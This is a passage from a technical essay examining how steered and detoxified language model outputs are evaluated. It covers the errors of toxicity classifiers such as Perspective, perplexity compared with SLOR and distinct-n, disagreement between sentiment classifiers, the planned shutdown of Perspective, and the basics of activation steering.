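The limit is 0.04 when $\varepsilon$ is one in 100 million and the document has 500 tokens. A filter that rejected nearly every text about female actors would stay within this limit. The model would then almost never write about female actors, but the loss would barely change.

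### Hostility that scores low

A classifier can also miss toxic text, especially when the hostility is polite, coded or presented as a joke. These misses are harder to find because nobody checks a text that scores 0.05 unless researchers sample low-scoring texts.

Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts experiment with a small GPT-2 model. Perspective scored 4.2 percent of the unsteered continuations at 0.5 or above, and none of the steered ones. They then used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean 13 minority groups without slurs or swearing. The share of steered continuations that scored as safe fell from 100 percent to 98.5 percent. Surana and colleagues interpret this drop as a weakness in DExperts, but their experiment can't show how large it is. They scored the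 continuations only with Perspective, and ToxiGen's creators designed it to contain the kind of hostility that classifiers overlook. The ToxiGen continuations were also up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave the model more room to write something offensive.

*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied a Chinese chatbot called Robert, whose replies had low average Perspective scores for toxicity and insult. The researchers then reread replies that had upset users and found harmful remarks phrased as slang or dark humour, including a joke about self-harm. They chose these replies because users had complained, so the study shows that Perspective misses such replies but not how often.

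A review by Hartmann and colleagues reports that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. On tweets by members of the US Congress, it matched human labels of political incivility poorly at every threshold. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets found, was 0.33 out of 1. Incivility is not quite what Perspective is meant to measure, so the low score is partly due to researchers using it for the wrong job. The review also finds that Perspective misses hate against marginalised groups while flagging harmless text that mentions them. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, since raising it misses more veiled hate and lowering it flags more harmless text.

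Detoxification can also make the classifier miss a larger share of toxic texts. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 toxic texts in the first row of the base-rate table are openly abusive and 200 are veiled, and that the classifier catches 95 percent of the open abuse and 20 percent of the veiled abuse, for the example's overall rate of 80 percent. If steering leaves 20 open and 80 veiled texts, the classifier catches 35 of those 100. With 198 false alarms, 15 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 29 percent if its true positive rate had stayed at 80 percent.

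### A case of high agreement

Classifiers and people can agree closely when the task is clear. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that change a small part of a chatbot's parameters so that it refuses a particular harmful request. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model from Google, as the safety classifier. Two annotators independently labelled responses from one edited model, Qwen2-7B, and resolved disagreements by discussion. The annotators' labels matched the classifier's in 95 to 98 percent of cases in every setting.

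The test set has 100 requests, so the published percentages reveal the direction of the errors. For one editing method in English, the counts were:

| | Unsafe by classifier | Unsafe by annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% |
| After editing | 7 | 3 | 96% |

Before editing, all four disagreements between the classifier and the annotators were unsafe responses that the classifier missed, and every flag was correct. After editing, all four were false alarms, so only three of the seven flags were correct. Agreement stayed at 96 percent, but a judge that called every response safe after editing would have agreed with the annotators 97 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

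The classifier was still right about the main result. Its count fell from 84 to 7, while the human count fell from 88 to 3, so the classifier slightly understated the success. For a weaker editing method, the two counts after editing were 31 and 29 in English and identical in both Chinese tests. Much of this agreement is probably because it is easier to judge whether a chatbot has explained how to hack a cash machine than whether half a sentence is rude.

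Dong and colleagues checked only the model that editing had damaged least. After strong editing, several others, including Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, answered almost entirely in repetitions such as "Car. Car. Car.", and the classifier labelled these answers safe. An annotator might do the same, even though the models had lost the ability to write a sentence rather than learned to refuse. Dong and colleagues therefore count both repetitive and unsafe answers as failures.

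### A case of weak agreement

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, found much less agreement in a competition to rewrite toxic Russian sentences politely. A classifier scored each rewrite for toxicity, and other models scored how well it kept the meaning and how fluent it was. The overall score was the product of these three scores. Ten to twelve crowd workers judged each sentence on the same qualities.

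One team trained its system on artificial sentences that got the highest automatic scores. The system ranked first on the automatic score, with 0.87, but last in the ranking by crowd workers, with 0.02. The workers ranked rewrites written by people first, but those rewrites came eleventh of 15 on the automatic score. On toxicity alone, the classifier judged 97 percent of the team's rewrites non-toxic, while the workers judged 25 percent non-toxic.

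Logacheva and colleagues conclude that automatic and human scores are only weakly related. Their toxicity figures show, more specifically, that the classifier could tell poor systems from decent ones but could not rank the decent ones. The correlation between the classifier's and the workers' toxicity scores is 0.69 across all 15 entries and 0.94 without the system that gamed the classifier. Most of that 0.94 comes from three crude entries, which deleted or replaced rude words or left the sentence unchanged, and which both the classifier and the workers scored low. Among the other eleven, the correlation is −0.09.

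The base-rate effect is a weaker explanation here than in the DeepMind study, because every original sentence was toxic and workers still rated about a fifth of the decent systems' rewrites as toxic. Veiled hostility can't explain the mismatch, because workers were told to count covert aggression and sarcasm as non-toxic. The better systems paraphrased freely instead of deleting words, and their sentences were harder to classify automatically.

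When judging rewrites, a classifier can use the original sentence as a reference point. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared the classifier's score for each rewrite with its scores for the toxic original and for a polite version written by a person. A rewrite got zero if the classifier rated it more toxic than the original, and full marks if the classifier rated it at least as neutral as the human version. This matched human judgements better than the plain score in eight of nine languages, but not in English, the language of nearly all the steering studies. The method also would not carry over directly to continuations, which have no original sentence to compare against.

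## Fluency and relevance: what perplexity misses

The steering papers use perplexity as a proxy for fluency, but perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and both dull and broken text can be very predictable.

### Perplexity, distinct-n and SLOR

To calculate perplexity, a scoring model reads a finished text and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. For a text $y$ of $m$ tokens,

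$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

If a scoring model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

Steering papers measure variety with distinct-n:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{total number of sequences of } n \text{ words}}$$

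The diversity score, computed over all 25 continuations of a prompt, falls both when a text repeats itself and when the model writes the same text every time. It doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so a list of random words with no repeats gets a perfect score of 1.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, adjusts for rare words. If $u(y_i)$ is the probability of a token without any context, then

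$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln u(y_i)\right)$$

and higher is better. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, give the example of "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The second sentence has a higher perplexity only because Tuvalu is a rarer word. If "Tuvalu" is a hundred times rarer than "France" both in this sentence and in general, the two sentences have the same SLOR.

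Kann and colleagues compared SLOR and perplexity with human fluency ratings of 2,955 sentences that computer systems had shortened. SLOR correlated with the ratings at 0.45 and perplexity at 0.33, so neither matched them closely. SLOR also does not penalize repetition. After a rare word has appeared several times, the scoring model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, but the word's probability regardless of context stays low, so each further repeat tends to raise SLOR.

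### Predictable nonsense and surprising prose

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the perplexities of some short texts from a study of steering LLMs towards topics such as carrots. The distinct-2 values here ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Text | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.18 |
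| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.91 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 1.00 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 1.00 |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and a grammatical but odd question has the highest, partly because the question is short and gives the scoring model little context for predicting its words. Across 48 combinations of models and steering methods, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as judged by a large language model. The share of different words in each text (distinct-1 for a single text) correlated with judged fluency at 0.81. That result probably depends on how often the steered models got stuck repeating themselves, and Macocco and colleagues doubt the measure would detect subtler damage.

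Repetition lowers perplexity even in text that was good to begin with. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took sentences from well-regarded Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each 12 times. The average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would not catch this repetition. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a model steered towards formality kept producing variations on "singular and singularly", but the text's perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text, below the study's cut-off of ten times.

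The most predictable writing is not the best. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human reference texts have a perplexity of 23.7, while one language model's overly smooth rewrites have a perplexity of 9.0. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that readers prefer text about as surprising as the average text from a good language model. They had five people rate each story or news summary. Texts whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the average got higher ratings than texts outside that range, and most of the lowest-rated texts were too predictable. A perplexity close to that of human text would therefore be a better target than the lowest possible value.

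Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain what a system gains by being predictable. Let $G$ be the distribution of the texts a system writes, $R$ the distribution of the scoring model, and $H(G)$ the entropy of $G$, which is high when the system's texts vary a lot. For texts of $m$ tokens, with the logarithm averaged over texts,

$$m \ln(\text{perplexity}) = H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, R)$$

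Perplexity can fall because a system's output becomes more like the scoring model's or because it becomes less varied, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. A system that always writes the scoring model's most probable text gets the lowest possible perplexity. To show that nonsense can also score well, Franca and Tong wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus. Its output has a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for text from a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model.

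Reporting distinct-n beside perplexity helps because repetitive text scores badly on distinct-n. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two by dividing the square of distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity. This gives 0.02 for the repeated carrots, 0.51 for the plain sentences, 0.35 for the rabbit and 0.26 for the odd question. The repeated carrots drop to last place, but the formula still ranks plain prose above imaginative prose.

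### Perplexity and human ratings in PPO-MCTS

Liu, Cohen and colleagues write that PPO-MCTS raises the success rate while keeping fluency, diversity and topicality. Their raters also judged fluency and topicality in the comparisons with plain PPO. Each cell lists the figure for PPO first and PPO-MCTS second.

| Task | Perplexity | More fluent (%) | More topical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive steering | 3.57 / 3.42 | 37 / 50 | 44 / 37 |
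| Negative steering | 3.57 / 3.44 | 44 / 34 | 50 / 30 |
| Toxicity reduction | 3.22 / 3.07 | 43 / 43 | 37 / 45 |

PPO-MCTS has lower perplexity by similar amounts in all three tasks, but the raters found it more fluent in positive steering, less fluent in negative steering and equally fluent in toxicity reduction.

Each row has 200 comparisons. If the percentages are majority votes, the sign test gives these results:

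- **Topicality in negative steering:** PPO leads by 100 to 60, with a $z$ of 3.2. Chance alone would produce so uneven a split about twice in a thousand studies.
- **Fluency in positive steering:** PPO-MCTS leads by 100 to 74, with a $z$ of 1.97, which is right at the 5 percent threshold.
- **Fluency in negative steering:** PPO leads by 88 to 68, with a $z$ of 1.6, which is not significant.
- **Topicality in the other two tasks:** the leads have a $z$ of 1.1 and 1.2, well within chance.

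With six comparisons in the table, one borderline result is not surprising. If the percentages instead count all 600 individual answers, and raters agreed on fluency as weakly as in the repeat of the DExperts study, both fluency leads in sentiment steering would be significant, but in opposite directions. Either way, the ratings contradict the claim that topicality was maintained in negative steering, and perplexity did not reveal this.

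The setting with the lowest perplexity in the paper is one of the least useful. When the search considers only one possible next token, perplexity is 2.22 and distinct-2 is 0.04. The program must then take the most probable token every time, so all 25 continuations of a prompt should be identical, which would give a distinct-2 of about 1/25, or 0.04. Widening the search to 50 tokens raises perplexity to 3.42, distinct-2 to 0.79 and the success rate from 64 to 87 percent.

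### Why perplexities from different papers are not comparable

Perplexity depends on the scoring model, how that model splits words into tokens, and the length of the text. Wang and colleagues found that good sentences of fewer than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Removing only the last punctuation mark from each sentence raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. Both findings matter for steering, where continuations have at most 20 tokens and often break off before the full stop.

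Results can differ even when two papers name the same scoring model. Quark reports a perplexity of 11.42 for unsteered GPT-2 Large and PPO-MCTS reports 3.50, both measured with GPT-2 XL. The base-2 logarithm of 11.42 is 3.51, so the PPO-MCTS figures may be logarithms of perplexities, although the paper does not describe them that way. If they are, its 3.42 and 3.57 correspond to perplexities of about 10.7 and 11.9. The paper's ranking of systems would not change, but a reader who compared 3.42 with Quark's 14.54 would wrongly conclude that PPO-MCTS writes far more predictable text.

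### Relevance when the sentiment must change

To steer a negative prompt toward a positive ending, a model has to write something that the original model hardly ever wrote after that prompt, and 20 tokens leave little room for a transition. The easiest ways to change the mood are to change the subject or contradict the opening, but both make the text less relevant. A good continuation changes the mood and still follows from the prompt. Liu, Cohen and colleagues give the example "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", where PPO's most probable next word is "bad". PPO-MCTS chooses "person" instead, which fits the grammar and allows a hopeful ending.

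The topicality question also covers tone, which favors texts that fail to change the sentiment. According to the classifier, 35 percent of PPO's continuations fail in negative steering, compared with 9 percent for PPO-MCTS, so some of PPO's lead in topicality may come from failing at the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO fails even more often in positive steering (48 percent against 13) but leads by only 7 points there, compared with 20 in negative steering. The difference between the two leads could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 9 points.

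Changing the sentiment does not always lower topicality ratings. On negative prompts, raters judged Quark's positive continuations more topical than those of unsteered GPT-2 in 32 percent of comparisons, and less topical in 7 percent. Raters who like one text better may favour it on every question. Researchers could separate relevance from tone by asking about each in its own question and comparing only pairs in which both texts have the requested sentiment.

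No standard automatic score measures topicality. Distinct-n doesn't take the prompt into account. Perplexity can if the scoring model is conditioned on the prompt, but a continuation that skilfully reverses the prompt's sentiment is improbable and would score worse than a predictable one that fails to reverse it.

Macocco and colleagues tried a different measure, the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation. This measure favours texts that restate the prompt. A dictionary-style definition of sound scored 0.66 for "Describe a sound", while a passage about travellers setting off at sunset scored only 0.33 for "Narrate a journey". The measure correlated at 0.83 with a language model's judgements of whether texts followed their instructions, but human raters agreed only moderately with those judgements and often marked down definitions that the language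 model had accepted. In sentiment steering, a continuation that repeated the prompt's words would probably score well even if it didn't continue the thought.

### Perplexity against SLOR

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran published steering systems on the same prompts and compared their perplexity and SLOR scores. Across the seven specialised sentiment systems, including DExperts, GeDi and PPLM, the correlation was −0.98, which is close to perfect agreement because low perplexity and high SLOR both count as good. When they added two chatbots that received written instructions, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMA 2 70B Chat, the correlation weakened to −0.07.

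The specialised systems seem to agree so well because SLOR's adjustment for rare words is nearly constant across them. Adding the logarithm of a system's perplexity to its SLOR roughly recovers this adjustment. The sum lies between 15.5 and 16.3 for the seven specialised systems, so for them SLOR does little more than reverse the perplexity ranking. For Falcon, the sum is about 20. If rare words were the reason, Falcon's words would have to be about 50 times rarer on average, which is hard to believe of a chatbot.

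A few extreme texts are a more likely cause. If nine texts have a perplexity of 50 and a tenth has 10,000, the average perplexity is 1,045, but averaging the logarithms, as SLOR does, gives the equivalent of 85. Falcon's average perplexity was 1,911 with plain instructions and 4,326 with examples added, while no specialised system exceeded 129. Such large values also dominate an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the systems, was 0.39 with the chatbots and 0.97 without them, so the two metrics still agreed to some extent.

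Lorandi and Belz conclude that SLOR fixes perplexity's bias against fluent but unusual text. But their study had no human ratings, so it shows that the metrics give different results for chatbots, not which metric is right. Kann and colleagues found that SLOR correlates better with human ratings, which is some evidence in its favour, but they tested it on shortened sentences rather than chatbot text.

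In the same study's test of steering towards a topic, CTRL had the lowest perplexity and the highest SLOR. Its distinct-2 was 4 percent, compared with 31 to 62 percent for the other systems. Lorandi and Belz describe CTRL's output as relatively fluent, but text that keeps reusing the same phrases could also produce these scores.

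## How the verdict depends on which classifier is used

Most published success rates come from a single classifier. In the study that also compared perplexity with SLOR, Lorandi and Belz scored every system's texts with three classifiers. They searched mainly the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language processing, for steering systems with public code and model files, then added two chatbots. This gave them 12 systems, and they tested nine of them on sentiment.

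### Nine systems and three sentiment classifiers

Each system generated one positive and one negative text for each of 7,231 prompts, with each of three random seeds. The prompts came from four datasets: 5,000 neutral prompts from the DExperts study, 35 short openings from the PPLM study, a set of story openings and a set of captions. Of the three classifiers, DistilBERT and T5 were trained on film-review sentences from SST-2, and DeBERTa was trained on reviews of businesses on Yelp.

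The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier judged to have the requested sentiment.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
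| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

(Prior CTG and DisCup put learned vectors in front of the prompt. CAT-PAW and BOLT adjust the probabilities of the next token. The chatbots' figures are for plain instructions without examples.)

GeDi ranks first with both SST-2 classifiers but fourth with DeBERTa, 11 points behind Prior CTG. The bottom five systems are in the same order with every classifier. All three classifiers would therefore support a claim that GeDi steers sentiment better than PPLM, but only the SST-2 classifiers would support a claim that it steers better than Prior CTG.

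The winner also depends on how the classifiers are combined. Prior CTG has the highest average, but GeDi wins if each text gets the label assigned by at least two of the three classifiers. In such a vote, the two SST-2 classifiers determine the label whenever they agree, regardless of DeBERTa's result. Lorandi and Belz rejected the vote for this reason and used the average, but the average still gives SST-2 two thirds of the weight. If the two training sets counted equally, GeDi would score 88.7 and fall behind LLaMA 2 as well. Because DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same labels, their agreement is weaker support for GeDi than agreement between classifiers trained on different labels would be.

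DeBERTa has a known bias against positive texts, which may explain part of GeDi's low score. When Lorandi and Belz tested the classifiers on Yelp reviews, DeBERTa recognised only 73 percent of the positive ones but, judging by its other published figures, about 99 percent of the negative ones. GeDi's scores fit this bias, since they were nearly perfect for negative targets and lower for positive ones. If every GeDi text were on target and DeBERTa made the same errors as on Yelp, GeDi would score 86 percent, not far above its actual 81. But by the same calculation no system could score above 86 percent, and Prior CTG scored 92.3. DeBERTa's error rate must therefore differ from one system's texts to another's, so no single correction would fix all its scores.

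The DeBERTa classifier also comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, so it might favour that system. The topic steering results count against this, because DeBERTa classifiers from the same paper gave Prior CTG 80 percent, lower than the 86 and 87 percent from the other two judges.

In topic steering too, classifiers with similarly high benchmark accuracy can score the same system very differently. The three topic classifiers labelled between 93.8 and 94.8 percent of news articles correctly, but their scores for PPLM were 66, 69 and 82 percent. PPLM ranked third with two of the classifiers and first with the other. Its test was easier than most of its rivals' because it could steer only towards science and technology, the topic on which systems generally did best.

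### Why DExperts scored 50 percent

DExperts scored 50.5 percent on the neutral prompts from its own study. Liu, Sap and colleagues had found an average success rate of 95.4 percent: 94.46 percent of its texts were positive after positive steering, and 3.77 percent were still positive after negative steering.

A different choice of classifier cannot explain a drop of this size. DExperts scored within half a point of 50 percent across the four datasets with all three judges, and a system that did no steering would score 50 percent. One of the judges is probably the same DistilBERT model that produced the original figure. The re-run on neutral prompts produced 30,000 texts, so chance would move the score by about 0.3 points in either direction, and a result of 50.5 is compatible with no steering.

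The likely cause is a setting in Lorandi and Belz's appendix, which lists a steering strength of $\alpha = 0.0$ for DExperts. Liu, Sap and colleagues had used 3.2 in either direction. At zero, DExperts still runs the positive and negative models but multiplies the difference between them by zero, which leaves plain GPT-2 Large. Lorandi and Belz write that they kept the original papers' settings, but they do not comment on this one.

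The appendix could contain a typing error, in which case something else disabled the steering. It is much less likely that DExperts doesn't work, because human raters in the original study clearly preferred it to GPT-2 at negative steering, which could not have happened if its output were no different from plain GPT-2's. An easy way to expose the problem would have been to include the unsteered model among the systems, which Lorandi and Belz did not do. Another would have been to reproduce a published score with the original classifier before switching to new ones.

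### Re-run scores and published scores

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with those in the original papers. The eight results cover six systems, two of which appear twice because they can steer both sentiment and topic.

| System and task | Published (%) | Re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
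| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude that results are mostly worse under a shared protocol than in the original evaluations, and that published claims may seriously misrepresent what systems can do.

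That conclusion depends heavily on DExperts. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.74, just short of significance with seven pairs, and the re-run scores are on average 1.5 points higher than the published ones. Even with DExperts included, only five of the eight scores fell, and at least five would fall 36 percent of the time if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

The remaining differences are as large as 27 points, but they cannot all be attributed to the classifiers. Each re-run replaced the single classifier with the average of three and also generated new texts. Some inputs changed too. For PPLM, Lorandi and Belz put the name of the target before the prompt, as in "positive:", which may have been enough to steer GPT-2 toward that target. To separate these causes, a study would have to score the original texts with the new classifiers and the new texts with the original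 classifier.

The study establishes that changing the classifier can reverse the order of leading systems even when the texts stay the same. Because it had no human raters, it can't show whether GeDi or Prior CTG steers sentiment better. It also gives no reason to revise the published results for DExperts.

### How Perspective's scores changed

The SST-2 classifiers are files that anyone can download, so they will give a text the same score in ten years. Perspective runs on Google's servers, and Jigsaw has retrained it several times. Pozzobon and colleagues found that Jigsaw announces only some updates on a mailing list and warns that it cannot notify users of every one. Users also cannot request an earlier version.

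A 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts almost halved the number of toxic prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The dataset had started with 25,000 sentences in each of four toxicity score bands. After the rescoring, the lowest band held 48,600 and the highest held 5,228.

Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes:

| Prompt | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
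|---|---|---|
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "Motley Fool Australia Investing Bitcoin crashes" | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" | 0.10 | 0.78 |

Retraining therefore probably made Perspective more accurate, at least on prompts like these. But a comparison is misleading when a paper copies a rival's score from an earlier publication and scores its own texts with the current version. In early 2023, another laboratory could have taken the published texts of UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method, presented them as the output of a new method, and reported a 29 percent improvement over UDDIA.

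When models have similar scores, small changes can also reorder them. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models by the share of their continuations that Perspective scored as toxic, and added new models over time without rescoring the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of them in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Thirteen models got new values and 24 changed rank, so at least 11 moved only because other models' scores had changed.

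The split between toxic and non-toxic prompts also goes out of date. The models tested in the RealToxicityPrompts paper looked less toxic when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations. Measured toxicity rose again once they also regrouped the prompts by their new scores, especially for toxic prompts, because the milder ones had left that group. Steering papers are mostly unaffected. Only 232 of roughly 77,000 non-toxic prompts became toxic, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 30 of them.

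Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their texts with the scores and the scoring date, and to rescore rivals' texts instead of copying the reported scores. They say a rival's old scores are not safely comparable if its texts are not public. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest that the maintainers rescore a fixed control set of texts whenever they add a model. If the control scores move, the classifier has changed and every earlier model needs rescoring. The maintainers can't use the shift in control scores to convert the old scores, because the changes affect some systems' texts more than others.

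### A survey of 241 papers

To find out how widely researchers had relied on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant titles, they obtained 397 papers in full, of which 229 used or studied Perspective. They found another 12 by tracing the sources of toxicity datasets.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
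|---|---|
| Comparison system for new toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of the 241 papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument or data filter, so its errors passed directly into their results or data. The first author categorized every paper by hand, mostly from short extracts. A language model's labels, based on the same extracts, matched the author's in 97 percent of cases on whether a paper belonged in the survey, but in only 80 percent on the type of use. After reviewing the disagreements, the author changed three labels. The total is therefore more reliable than the split between categories.

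Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers used the Perspective score for purposes it was not meant for, measuring hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. They also point out that Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to annotators who labelled the training data accepted either. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. Many chatbot answers exceed that limit, though a 20-token continuation fits easily within it.

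The most serious criticism from Hartmann and colleagues is that evaluation with Perspective is circular, because researchers used its scores to select training data for some models and label examples for others, then used Perspective again to grade the results. Their example, DExperts, only partly fits this criticism. Its expert models were trained on human labels for comments that Jigsaw had published, so DExperts shares data with Perspective but did not learn from its scores. Quark is a better example because it used the scores as its reward.

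The survey, part of a position paper, counts how often researchers used Perspective but does not test how many of their conclusions would change under another classifier. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

### What will be lost when Perspective closes

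Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 because, it says, there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no help with moving to another one. It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026, so only existing users can still score texts.

After Perspective closes, new methods can't be scored on the same scale as old ones. Nobody will be able to check Quark's published toxicity probability of 0.035, and a method from 2027 can be compared with Quark only if Quark's texts are available for another judge to score. It will also be impossible to exactly repeat the detoxification training of Quark and the PPO models that used the same reward, because every training step needs scores from Perspective. Sentiment experiments with the DistilBERT classifier are unaffected.

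To save part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues rescored 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the 5.9 million resulting scores. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts and the outputs of several steering methods, but their list omits the continuations from DExperts, Quark and PPO-MCTS. The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts. Users must get those from the original sources, some of which may disappear. Perspective does not report its version number, so each score carries only a date. Researchers can use the stored scores to recheck old texts against one late version of Perspective, but not to evaluate texts outside the archive.

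### Possible replacements

Until a proper successor exists, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with fixed versions. A fixed version prevents silent retraining, but it will slowly become outdated as slang and coded insults change. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. It therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and probably shares many of Perspective's errors. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

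OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and has the same weakness, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are safety classifiers that researchers can download and keep. They read a written policy along with the text, so a study can state exactly what it counts as toxic. But two studies that use the same model with different policies measure different things.

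Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. Among other things, every release should have a citable version, the score should reflect how much people agree about a text, and the tool should be independent of the systems it grades. They also want it to account for who is speaking and to whom, which would help distinguish reclaimed slurs from attacks. That would mean collecting more personal data about the people most exposed to abuse, a conflict they acknowledge but do not resolve. They propose that three academic associations set up a permanent working group to oversee such tools, and ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. They do not estimate the cost, and no lasting source of funding exists.

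Many researchers may instead use general language models as judges. Hartmann and colleagues ask anyone who does so to publish the model's settings and full instructions. Even then, the company that hosts the model may update or withdraw it, and a small change in the instructions could change the scores.

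## Language-model judges and human ratings of activation steering

Many recent studies of activation steering use a language-model judge, a general language model given written instructions to rate or compare texts. In a few, people also rated the same texts.

### How activation steering works

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer reads and updates. The list has 2,304 numbers in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To make a steering vector for positive sentiment, researchers run the model on $N$ pairs of positive and negative texts, record the activations $a$ at one layer, and average the differences:

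$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right]$$

While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h_t$ of each token:

$$h_t' = h_t + \lambda v$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how far steering moves the activations, and a negative value moves them in the opposite direction. If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on positive texts and (1, 2) on negative ones, the steering vector would be the difference between the averages, (2, −1). A strength of 0.5 would move a token's activation from (2, 2) to (3, 1.5), close to the positive average. A strength of 5 would move it to (12, −3), far from both averages.

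The later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, so their output becomes unreliable when an activation is far outside the usual range. The model may then write words loosely associated with the steering vector. Each word becomes context for the next, and the text can start to repeat.

Researchers can build a steering vector from recorded activations or train one until it makes the model reproduce a given sentence. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) tried both approaches on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The experiment with trained vectors took about 150 hours on a set of Yelp reviews, whereas recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset.

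Steering strengths from different studies are not comparable, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector, the model and the number of layers steered. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) scaled every vector to length 1, but to steer towards fear they used a strength of 30 in Gemma 2 2B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How language models judge steered text

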